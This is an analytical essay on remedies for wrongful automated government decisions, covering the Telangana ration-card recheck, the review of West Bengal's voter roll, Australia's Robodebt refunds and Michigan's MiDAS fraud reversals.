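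The success rate for automated refusals could be higher or lower than these. It could be higher because software sometimes makes simple factual errors, and an official who sees that a car belongs to somebody else has little reason to keep counting it. It could be lower because software may stop at the first condition an applicant appears to fail. After correcting the error about Ms Tolley's car, an official would still have to assess her household income. An agency could find out which effect is stronger by recording, for every returned case, whether software made the first decision and what happened next.

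### Why the rates differ

Schuck and Elliott counted only major changes as success, while Walker and Saywell counted applicants receiving any of the relief at issue. Schuck and Elliott's 40% success rate might have been higher if they had included small improvements. None of the studies checked whether the new decisions were correct, so a high success rate is not evidence that officials decide accurately.

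The applicant's chances also depend on why the court found the decision unlawful. An agency that gave poor reasons can refuse again with better ones, but one that misread the law or relied on a false fact may have no grounds left to refuse. For example, a ruling that Ms Tolley should have had a chance to comment on the car would help her less than a ruling that her brother's wages do not count.

The more discretion an official has left, the easier it is to find a new ground for refusal. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as before, unless the court gives a specific, enforceable order. They were writing about environmental regulation and offered this as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis probably applies less to benefits with fixed conditions, where an official who accepts the facts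 may have to approve the claim.

New evidence can hurt applicants as well as help them, particularly if their circumstances have changed. If the agency assesses Ms Tolley's household as it is now, and her brother has had a pay rise since the first refusal, she could lose a claim she would have won a year earlier.

Settlements remove many cases before a judge rules. Housing and homelessness made up about a quarter of the judicial reviews started in England and Wales, but only 2% of those that reached a final hearing in Bondy and colleagues' sample. In their earlier research, 62% of homelessness cases settled before a judge decided whether to give permission. If agencies concede their most obvious mistakes early, the cases left for judgment are more doubtful, and a study of judgments will understate how often challenges succeed.

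It can also be hard to tell a settlement from a remand. The Social Security Administration's *National New Court Cases and Court Remand Activity FY 2025* indicates that American Social Security officials may themselves ask for a case back while it is in court. An agency that does this may already have noticed its mistake, or it may want a chance to write a refusal that a court will uphold.

The selection of cases before court works in the other direction. Suing takes money, persistence and usually a lawyer, and lawyers are more likely to accept cases with good documents, so the people in these studies probably had stronger claims than the average person whom an agency wrongly refused. Walker and Saywell's sample also leaves out everyone whose case the government settled, because it came from court opinions.

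Courts decide some of the strongest claims themselves instead of sending them back. American appeals courts did this in roughly one in five of the immigration cases that Walker studied, and many of the judges worried that the immigrant would lose before the agency. Those cases are not among the 213 remands, so the 51% success rate might have been higher if the courts had sent every case back.

None of the studies compared claimants who won with similar people who had not gone to court, so they cannot show how many of the favourable decisions the rulings caused. An agency may change its mind for other reasons. Of the 103 English claimants in the survey who lost in court, 41 still gained something tangible, according to their solicitors. One council won its case over cuts to respite care for disabled people but kept the care at the same level.

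### What happens to 1,000 wrongful refusals

All of these success rates cover only people who have already won in court. Someone who has just been wrongly refused needs to know their overall chance of getting an award, which is the product of three shares.

In a hypothetical example, an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people who meet every condition for a benefit. Of these, 10% go to court, judges set aside the refusal in 50% of those cases, and the agency then grants the benefit to 60% of the people who won.

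1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 30

Only 30 of the 1,000 get the benefit. Of the 970 who do not, 900 never go to court, 50 lose there, and 20 win but the agency refuses them again. These second refusals are the most frustrating, since those people did everything right, but they make up only about 2% of the 970.

The 50% is close to the English success rate in court, and the 60% is close to the Australian success rate after court. The 10% is a guess. Walker and Saywell report that American appeals courts review fewer than 2% of the government's immigration decisions, but those decisions include ones the immigrant won, so the figure does not show how many wrongly refused people sue.

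The next table changes one share at a time, first by ten percentage points and then to 100%.

| Assumption changed | Go to court | Win in court | Get the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 20% go to court, instead of 10% | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| 60% win in court, instead of 50% | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| The agency grants 70% after a win, instead of 60% | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Everyone goes to court | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
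| Everyone who goes to court wins | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| The agency grants the benefit to every winner | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the share of people who sue by ten percentage points doubles the number of awards, while the same increase at either later step adds five or six. The difference is partly arithmetic, since raising any of the three shares by half would produce 45 awards. But the share who sue starts so low that it can grow tenfold, while the share who win in court can only double and the share who get the benefit after winning can grow by less than that. If everyone who sued won, the number of awards would rise by only as much as if another 100 people sued.

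The calculation treats the three shares as independent, but they probably are not. For example, the next 100 people to sue might have weaker documents or no lawyer. Suppose only 25% of them won, and the agency granted the benefit to 60% of the winners. They would add 15 awards instead of 30, for a total of 45. That total is still higher than a ten-point improvement at either later step would produce.

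Settlements would also change the result. Suppose the agency settles with 40 of the original 100 challengers and gives 30 of them the benefit. Of the 60 who go to judgment, 30 win, and 18 of those get the benefit. The total rises from 30 awards to 48, but a study of court rulings would find only 18 of them, because the other 30 came from settlements.

Delay means fewer people get the money when they need it. Only 30% of the decisions in Walker and Saywell's sample came within a year of the court's ruling. If that also held for the 30 successful people in the original example, about nine would have the benefit within a year of the ruling.

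### Which reforms would help most

If these assumptions are roughly right, the most useful reforms would help people recognise and challenge wrong refusals. A letter that listed the car would help people in Ms Tolley's position more than a better-drafted court order, because most of them will never get a court order. Longer time limits would help those who discover the error late.

Legal aid might raise all three shares. *Judicial review provides value for money* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) reports that in England and Wales, 65% of legally aided claimants gained something tangible from their cases, compared with 42% of those who paid privately. The difference remained after adjusting for who had won in court and how broad the case was. The funding may still not have caused the better results, since the two groups may have wanted different things from their lawsuits.

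Agencies could also reopen the refusals themselves, without anyone having to sue. If officials reviewed the cases of all 1,000 people in the example and approved 60%, 600 would get the benefit. Even a poor review that approved only 10% would help 100 people, more than three times as many as the courts did.

The agency does not know which refusals are wrongful. If 1,000 wrongful refusals are mixed in with 9,000 correct ones, officials must look at all 10,000 files to find them. At half an hour per file, that would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

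## Court-ordered rechecking of ration cards and voter rolls in India

India's Supreme Court has ordered two mass reviews. In 2022 it told the state of Telangana to recheck about 1.9 million cancelled ration cards, and in 2026 it had judges examine about six million entries on West Bengal's voter roll. Both disputes began with software that matched names across inconsistent government records.

### How the software found a car

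A ration card lets a poor household buy subsidised grain. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, could once buy rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. In Telangana, a household qualifies only if its income is below a limit (200,000 rupees a year, or about $2,400, in cities) and no member has a regular job or owns a business or a four-wheeled vehicle.

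Officials used to check these conditions by visiting homes and examining papers. In 2016 the state gave them Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that officials still had to verify claims physically, but also had to consult the system before deciding and could override it only by supplying reasons and evidence. Although the system was formally a decision-support tool, officials with many cases to process had an obvious reason to agree with it, because overriding it took more work.

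The databases spell names and addresses differently, so a search for exact matches would miss many people. Samagra Vedika instead uses a technique called entity resolution, which Amnesty International describes in three stages:

1. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that cannot be the same person and groups those that look alike.
2. It compares the remaining pairs on details such as name, address and date of birth, and estimates how likely each pair is to be one person.
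3. It gathers the pairs it accepts into a single profile.

If the profile then contains a car or a taxable house, the system marks the household as ineligible. In Bee's case it matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

Any such system needs a cut-off for how alike two records must be to count as a match. A loose cut-off finds more real car owners whose names are misspelled, but it also wrongly links more cars to people who don't own them. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, argues that a government has to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the software, and that this pushes it towards a loose cut-off. Nobody outside the government can check where Telangana set its cut-off. The state refused to release the source code because the vendor, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it, and Amnesty had to abandon an audit for lack of access.

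### A short order

The activist S.Q. Masood sued on behalf of households that had lost their cards without a hearing. The state's High Court dismissed his case because the government had lifted its COVID-19 lockdown. He appealed, and two Supreme Court judges heard him on April 27, 2022. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that they told the state's lawyer that it could not cancel cards before verifying them, and that this was "not a luxury litigation".

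In a written order of about a page in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India told the state to carry out "a field verification" of all the ration cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. The state had to do this "expeditiously" and consider any cardholder's representations "without undue delay". Its most senior civil servant had to file an affidavit describing any checks made before the cancellations and the steps taken since. The case would return to court three weeks later.

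A home visit is a good remedy for this kind of error. Bee said officials would have seen how she lived if they had come, but nobody did. The judges also had a chance to tighten the order on the return date.

However, the order did not set the cancellations aside, so households stayed without cards while they waited, much as under the American practice of remand without vacatur. It did not provide rice in the meantime, set a final date, require reasons for a second refusal, or mention Samagra Vedika. Officials could therefore visit a family, check the same system and refuse again. In January 2024 Masood still described the case as pending before the Supreme Court.

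### What the 7.5% measures

By July 2022, the latest month with published figures on the recheck, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification, processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471.

15,471 ÷ 205,734 = 7.5%

The figures show that officials approved 7.5% of the applications they had processed. They do not support the Pulitzer Center article's conclusion that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, because the approval rate differs from the error rate of the cancellations in three ways.

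Officials had not processed 286,165 applications, or 58% of the total. The approval rate would fall to 3.1% if they refused all of these and rise to 61.3% if they approved them all. The final rate would probably be nearer the low end, but that depends on whether officials had started with the easy cases, the hard ones or the nearest ones.

The calculation also leaves out most affected households. The court ordered verification of every cancelled card, but the state's figures cover only the 491,899 applications, about a quarter of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. Some of the other households had presumably died out, moved away or become richer. Others may never have heard about the recheck, or may have given up after years of refusals. Applicants might have had stronger claims than the rest, which would make 7.5% too high for the whole group.

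Finally, the decision a family received in 2022 does not prove whether the earlier cancellation was right. A family that owned a car in 2016 might since have sold it, and an official might have found some other reason to refuse a family that never owned one. The software also did not cause all of the 1.86 million cancellations counted by the Pulitzer Center, because that count begins in 2014, two years before the state started using Samagra Vedika for food.

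The real error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 7.5%. To estimate it, the state could have drawn a few thousand cancelled cards at random, sent officials to each address and asked them to record separately whether the original ground for cancellation was true and whether the household qualified now. That would have taken far less time than visiting everyone. At half an hour each, 1.9 million visits would take 950,000 hours, or a year's work for almost 600 people, not counting travel.

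### Bismillah Bee's second refusal

Ms Tolley's case is invented, but Bee's closely resembles it. The state cancelled her card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from Masood's organisation, she obtained the car's registration number and traced the real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong, but then told her that her family's income was over the limit.

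According to the Pulitzer Center's account, the income finding was also wrong, and Bee qualified on other grounds, including her age and widowhood. The account does not date this refusal, so it may have come before the Supreme Court's order. But the order would not have prevented it, because officials who are only required to verify can replace a disproved reason with another, and Bee would have to start collecting evidence again. She was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after losing the card.

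Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman whom the system had linked to a car, did better in court. In November 2023 the High Court ruled on the merits that she was eligible for a card, but she had to wait until the state issued new ones. She had been paying dealers ten rupees a kilogram for ration rice that should have cost her three.

### The state's reply

Telangana's government rejected the criticism. It had said that the system attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology, said the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious objection to simply returning to human checks, because an official who can choose to approve a family may also ask it for money.

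Ranjan gave a different number in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), saying the algorithm now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. He said officials personally verified cases in which it had missed a genuine beneficiary.

Even if both figures are right, many refusals could be wrong. Suppose 100,000 households apply and 5,000 of them own a car. Software that catches 95% of the owners correctly refuses 4,750 households. If it also wrongly identifies 5% of the other 95,000 as car owners, it refuses another 4,750 by mistake, so half of its refusals are wrong. The state may have meant 5% of something else, such as the cancellations. That would still be as many as 95,000 households out of 1.9 million.

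Meanwhile, the state was again using Samagra Vedika to process applications for new cards, South First reported in January 2024. Later rounds seem to have involved more checking in person. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes teams checking vehicles and electricity bills at applicants' homes. Murthy (2025) reports in *Telangana* that by July 2025 officials had approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391 of the more than 2.8 million new applications received that year.

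The state approved about 96% of the applications it decided, but that rate does not measure the result of the recheck, because these were new applications from anyone who wanted a card. The state had 8,995,282 cards before it began issuing these new ones, according to Deccan Chronicle, and 10,542,188 by July 2026, according to the newspaper's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*. Some of the additional 1.5 million probably went to households that had lost a card years earlier. The state has not published how many, so the final result of the Supreme Court's order is unknown.

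### How software flagged West Bengal's voters

The Election Commission of India began a "special intensive revision" (SIR) of West Bengal's voter roll in November 2025. It wanted to link each voter to the 2002 roll, either directly or through an older relative. The Commission digitised the old roll, used software to convert the names from Bengali to English, and compared the results with voters' forms.

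Software then looked for "logical discrepancies", such as a father's name that did not match, an implausible age gap between a voter and a parent, or too many voters claiming the same ancestor. It flagged about 13.6 million people, according to SCC Online, many of whom had done nothing odd. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, cites the surname Xalxo, which is common among the Oraon, a tribal community. The software converted its Bengali spelling into "Khalkho" and found a mismatch. It also flagged people who had shortened Mohammed to Md.

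The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices". It said registration officers signed each one after considering information from local staff. The Collective concluded that this misled the court, after reviewing internal data and interviewing officials. They included two registration officers who were each signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day with the help of a few deputies. If four people split 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they would have less than 30 seconds for each.

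Both accounts may be literally true, since officers did sign the notices, but the Collective's account of what the signatures meant is more convincing. A senior election official nearly conceded the point, telling the journalists that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree, I suppose". The Commission did not answer the Collective's questions.

### Two minutes for each voter

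In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the names of flagged voters in public places and give each person a hearing. On February 20 it took the remaining decisions away from the Commission's officials. Supreme Court Observer's *SC turns to Calcutta HC for adjudication of LD claims* reports that the judges saw a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government and wanted judicial officers, meaning lower-court judges, to decide.

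Unlike an ordinary remittal, this solved the problem of independence, but the number of cases was enormous. The Chief Justice of the Calcutta High Court wrote two days later that 250 judges would need 80 days even if each decided 250 cases a day. The arithmetic works for the five million cases in the order that Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026) quotes:

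250 judges × 250 cases × 80 days = 5,000,000 cases

The same article's headline gives the number of cases as eight million. With 250 judges and 80 days, that would mean 400 cases per judge per day, which does not match the letter. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a judge would have 1.9 minutes per case at 250 cases a day and 1.2 minutes at 400.

On February 24 the Supreme Court let more junior judges take part and allowed the High Court to borrow others from two neighbouring states. About 700 judges eventually did the work. By the end of March they were deciding between 175,000 and 200,000 cases a day, according to The Hitavada's *SIR in WB* (2026). That is about 250 to 286 cases per judge each day, so the extra judges sped up the process without giving each voter's case more time.

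They finished about six million cases in roughly six weeks and removed 2.716 million people from the roll, or 45%. The Commission's lawyer put the rejection rate at 47% in court on April 13. Justice Joymalya Bagchi was not impressed by the figure, saying that 70% accuracy should count as "excellent" when someone goes through 1,000 documents a day, according to LiveLaw's *'If Winning Margin Is 2 % & 15% Couldn't Vote?'* (2026).

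Nobody had measured the judges' accuracy, so his 70% was only an illustration. If it were correct, about 1.8 million of the six million decisions would be wrong, some of them in favour of people who should not have been on the roll. His figure of 1,000 documents is consistent with the other numbers, at about four documents per case.

At half an hour per case, 700 judges would have needed about 536 working days, too long to finish before the April election. But two minutes per case leaves little time to read other evidence, which experiments suggest people need to catch errors made by software. The court might have reduced the number of cases first by clearing voters whose only problem was a common variation in spelling. A local election officer told the Collective that half the people summoned in his area would not have needed to attend if he had been free to review their cases. Nobody tested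 that estimate elsewhere, but even a much smaller reduction would have given the judges more time for the doubtful cases.

### Appeals that came after the vote

On March 10 the Supreme Court ordered an appeals process, and ten days later the Commission set up 19 tribunals of retired High Court judges. When the tribunals began hearing cases on April 13, the Commission had already frozen the roll for the first day of voting, April 23. The second day of voting was April 29.

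At first the court refused to help people whose appeals were pending, but on April 16 it ordered that anyone a tribunal cleared at least two days before polling could vote. Only 136 people benefited in time for the first polling day, according to Scroll's *Bengal SIR*. Across both days the number was 1,607, according to The Indian Express' *Until mid-May, barely 6,000 appeals cleared by Bengal SIR tribunals*. That was about one in every 1,700 people the judges had removed, and the rest could not vote.

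The court had declined to set the tribunals a timetable. When a lawyer asked for one on April 13, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked whether the lawyer wanted to put former chief justices "under pressure" (Bar and Bench, *Can't interfere with poll results*). Justice Bagchi said the court might have to consider the excluded voters if they outnumbered the winning margin in a seat. The Commission later opposed a request for new elections in 31 seats, arguing that the revision had not affected the results (Roy, *SIR did not affect electoral results*). Anyone wrongly removed lost a vote even if the results were unaffected.

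The tribunals sped up after the election, but only slightly in relation to the 3.8 million appeals they had received.

| Date in 2026 | Appeals decided | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | 6,581 | 4,043 accepted, 1,267 rejected, the rest unclear |
| August 7 | 82,782 | 75,443 ended with the voter on the roll, 7,339 with the voter off it |
| September 21 | 126,194 | About 93% in the voter's favour, according to the petitioners' lawyer |

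*West Bengal SIR* (Bar and Bench, 2026) gives the August figures, and *Supreme Court Hints Steps To Fast-Track Pending WB SIR Appeals* (Saxena, 2026) gives the September ones. Between those two dates, the tribunals decided about 965 appeals a day. At that pace, they would need more than ten years to clear the 3.7 million still pending.

### Whose appeals succeeded?

The 93% is evidence, but not proof, that nearly all the judges' removals were wrong. Deleted voters filed 2.22 million of the appeals, and state election officials filed the other 1.61 million against people whom the judges had cleared. If an official's appeal fails, the voter stays on the roll, and the published totals appear to count this as an "inclusion" too.

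The Civic Research Group, a Kolkata collective, checked individual appeals on the Commission's website. It found decisions by September 28 on only 37,272 of the 1.92 million deleted voters' appeals it could trace, according to The Siasat Daily's *Bengal SIR* (2026). Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* (2026) reports that the group also found 81,242 decided appeals filed by officials. The two counts differ in dates and coverage, but together they suggest that officials filed roughly two-thirds of the decided appeals.

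By a rough calculation, most of the deleted voters would still have got back on the roll. If 93% of the 126,194 decisions favoured the voter, about 8,800 did not. Even if all of those 8,800 concerned the 37,272 deleted voters, about 28,400 of them, or 76%, would have been restored.

The early approval rate cannot be used to forecast the outcome of the remaining appeals, as the researchers warn. Hooghly district accounted for more than half of the deleted voters' decided appeals, while Murshidabad, which had the most appeals, had 275 decisions. The tribunals read the papers first and planned to hold hearings only for doubtful cases, so they may have decided the clearest cases first. But a success rate near three-quarters in any large group is alarming when the decision being appealed was supposed to be the careful human one.

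Officials appealed in the cases of about half the people whom the judges had cleared, which made the queue much longer. The Commission told the court in October that state officials had filed the appeals under their own legal powers and that the matters "were not brought to the Commission", according to Hindustan Times' *Election Commission cites SC orders to justify 1.61 million appeals* (2026). The Commission relied on two April orders recognising that election authorities could appeal. A senior official called the appeals "just a technicality", since the voters remained on the roll.

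In March, a judge cleared Hasana Bibi Molla after software had flagged a spelling mismatch. She voted on April 29, but by then she had learned that officials were challenging her inclusion on the voter roll. Her family has been unable to follow the appeal online since September 18, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026), and nobody has called her to a hearing.

The tribunals have also been losing judges. T.S. Sivagnanam, whose tribunal had made 27% of all the decisions by mid-May, resigned that month. A fourth judge from the original 19 left in November, according to Evartha, a Malayalam-language news site. Das (2026) reports in *West Bengal SIR Appellate Tribunal Judge Offers To Resign* that another had offered to resign in the autumn because of a 70-kilometre daily commute on bad roads.

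On November 23 the Supreme Court changed the order in which the tribunals were to hear appeals. It told them to take deleted voters' appeals first, beginning with those in Kolkata, where municipal elections were approaching, and to leave the officials' appeals for later. It also told the Commission to add tribunals, according to Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals*. The direction was sensible but would have been more useful in April. At the August-to-September pace, the deleted voters' appeals alone would still take about six years.

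### Applying, deciding and waiting

| | Telangana's recheck | West Bengal's first review | West Bengal's appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to apply? | The order covered every cancelled card, but the state counted applications | Nobody; the judges took every remaining flagged case | Each deleted voter, or an official opposing a cleared one |
| Who decided? | State officials | About 700 judges from the lower courts | Retired High Court judges in 19 tribunals |
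| How fast? | 42% of applications in about three months | Six million cases in about six weeks | About 3% of appeals in six months |
| What did people have meanwhile? | No card, so no subsidised grain | A place on the roll marked "under adjudication" | No vote if deleted; a vote if cleared |

In West Bengal, 82% of the deleted voters whose records researchers could verify had appealed, while in Telangana the applications amounted to about a quarter of the cancelled cards. Timing and help probably explain the difference more than the value of a vote or of rice. West Bengal's deletions came just before an election, when volunteers were running camps to help people appeal online. Telangana had cancelled cards over several years without telling the holders. A court that wants a recheck to reach everyone should therefore require the agency to start from its own list of cancellations, as West Bengal's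 first review did with its list of flagged voters.

That first review was not careful, even though independent judges carried it out, because the deadline gave them less time than a conscientious official would need. Telangana's officials nominally had more time, but they worked for the government that had cancelled the cards. Neither group worked under an order that protected people if the review ran late.

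The court could have chosen a different default in each dispute. It could have restored rations until an official visited, although some households that did not qualify would have received grain. The choice was harder for voters, because wrongly letting someone vote and wrongly stopping them are both irreversible. But the court knew that the first decisions had been rushed, so the better risk would have been to let people vote in April if they had a pending appeal and a documented link to the 2002 roll.

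An error on one list can also spread to the other. At the November hearing, a lawyer warned that people removed from West Bengal's voter roll might have trouble getting rations, and the judges told him to raise the issue in the High Court, according to NDTV's *Supreme Court Asks Poll Body To Add Tribunals*. Telangana is now revising its voter roll too, and Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026) reports that petitioners are challenging the use of a family certificate based on ration-card data as proof of eligibility. If officials rely on that certificate, a household that lost its ration card because of someone else's car could find it harder to prove that its members are eligible to vote.

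## Mass reassessment and repayment in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

India's courts had to find people who should have stayed on a list. Governments in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands instead had to work out whom to repay, after taking money from hundreds of thousands of people with the help of software. Australia cancelled a whole class of debts, Michigan's staff decided each fraud case again, and the Netherlands paid parents a flat sum after a quick check, then assessed them individually.

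### How averaging creates a debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From July 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these reports with tax office records, which often covered much longer periods. Its software divided the recorded earnings evenly among the fortnights.

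Suppose that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. He claims the benefit only in the 13 fortnights without work and correctly reports that he earned nothing, so he gets the full $500 each time. The tax office has one figure for him, $26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be much lower:

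$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The software therefore concludes that he received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights:

13 × $450 = $5,850

He owes nothing. But someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming for 13 of them, would owe the full $5,850 and have the same yearly total on their tax record.

The government first sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. People often struggled to find payslips from several years earlier. If no adequate answer arrived, the system treated the average as fact and issued a bill. By November 2019 the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

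A tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The government did not change the system or appeal to a court that could have settled the question. Each ruling therefore helped only the person who had brought the case, and the software kept billing other people.

### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Deanna Amato did not know about her debt because the letters went to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid, which describes her lawsuit as a test case, says the government claimed $2,754, added a penalty and seized her tax refund. After she went to court, the government reduced the debt to $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

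Amato's case continued, unlike Allan Yorston's, which New Zealand's justice ministry had made moot by correcting his record. On November 27, 2019, the Australian government agreed to court orders stating that the original debt had no valid basis. Officials had spread her yearly income over 26 fortnights with "no probative material" to show that she had earned it evenly, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. Amato, who had already got her money back, received $92 in interest, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019).

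The orders dealt only with her debt, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The government had announced a week earlier that it would stop raising such debts, but it took another six months to promise refunds for the old ones.

### Refunds without an application

In May 2020 the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would refund all repayments on debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. It wrote to the people affected from July 13 and started paying on July 27. By November 16, when the parties settled a class action over the scheme, it had refunded $707.9 million (94%) of the $751 million in repayments. It also reduced the unpaid debts to zero.

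The refunds were quick because officials only had to check how the agency had calculated each debt, not whether the person had actually been overpaid. In the class action, however, the government argued that some people had been overpaid, including four of the lead applicants, and that it could keep their money. The court never had to rule on that argument. Some refunds probably went to people who owed something, but the judgment contains no estimate of how many.

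The refunds could also treat similar people differently. Suppose two people each received $800 too much, and averaging produced a debt of $3,000 for both. The first ignores the letters, loses a $3,000 tax refund, and later gets all of it back. The second sends in payslips straight away, an official calculates the correct debt, and he pays $800. He gets nothing back, because his debt was based on his payslips. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action were ineligible for compensation for reasons like his. Justice Murphy thought their legal claims were weak, since the final calculations used accurate information. That makes sense legally, but it leaves the person who cooperated $800 worse off than the person who did not.

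The 2021 settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. A simple interest formula set each person's share. After $8.4 million in lawyers' fees, the average share for the roughly 394,000 eligible people was about $260. They did not have to register. The benefits agency sorted them into categories and calculated the payments, an accounting firm checked its work, and the class's lawyers could dispute the results.

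The settlement also included a declaration that debts based only on averaging were invalid. Most people had their refunds by then, so a court-appointed lawyer representing class members' interests saw little practical benefit in the declaration. Murphy disagreed. He described the refund programme as a "political promise", which a later government could withdraw, whereas anyone the programme had missed could rely on the declaration in court.

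### What the Royal Commission changed

Murphy approved the 2021 settlement partly because he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, published thousands of documents, many of which the class's lawyers had never seen. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out the warning and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended.

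Two class members then sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that the class could sue for misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires proof that officials knew, or recklessly ignored the possibility, that they were acting unlawfully and that their actions would cause harm. The parties settled again in 2025. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the earlier approval and approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for compensation.

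This time people can choose between a flat payment and an individual assessment:

- People who lost money to an invalid debt can take $1,750 without proving anything further.
- People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss.
- Anyone in these groups can instead claim their actual losses. The scheme caps compensation for psychiatric illness at $50,000 and for most other distress at $20,000, but it does not cap aggravated damages, which compensate for especially offensive conduct.
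- Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths a Robodebt contributed to can claim if they became psychiatrically ill as a result. They have to go through an individual assessment.

The administrators expect to make the flat payments by February 2027 and to finish the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the orders in Amato.

The new scheme is more generous but harder to join, because people had to register. About 116,000 registered, a rate of 34.4%. One objector pointed out that many victims were poor or vulnerable and might not realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. Beach considered the rate "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". He accepted that some people might not have registered because they struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, which therefore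 benefits financially if eligible people don't claim.

Individual assessment is also expensive. The law firm running the scheme estimates its costs at $56.9 million, or about $490 for each person who registered. The government pays these costs separately, so they do not reduce anyone's compensation.

### Michigan checks its fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake before Robodebt began. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages. Michigan then found that the person had committed fraud and added penalties to the debt.

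The agency later reviewed these findings without waiting for people to ask. It began with cases that the program had decided alone. In Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), a trade union body reports that staff checked 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

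| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The better-known 93% figure covers only the first batch, but the agency's director was still citing it in 2023 as the system's error rate. Both the 93% and the 85% measure wrong findings of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing. In most reversals, the agency decided that the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. These people escaped the fraud penalty but might still have had to repay the benefits.

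Findings that had gone to an investigator were wrong about half as often, perhaps because the investigators caught some errors or received different kinds of cases. Their 44% error rate was still very high for accusations of fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals from this group. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on averaged wages. The investigators had evidently accepted the same faulty assumption as the program.

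The review rightly kept the burden of proof off the person accused. If an employer would not provide a weekly breakdown of wages, the agency reversed the finding. Under Robodebt, the person accused lost if payslips were missing.

In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. The people accused in the other 93% had not appealed, and their fraud findings would probably have stood if the agency had not reopened the cases itself.

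The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Only 13% of the 6,872 reversals in the batch led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty in the remaining cases.

### Who could sue Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910 for benefits he had received after leaving his job. He objected in time, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before dealing with his objection. That September the agency accepted that he had been eligible, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

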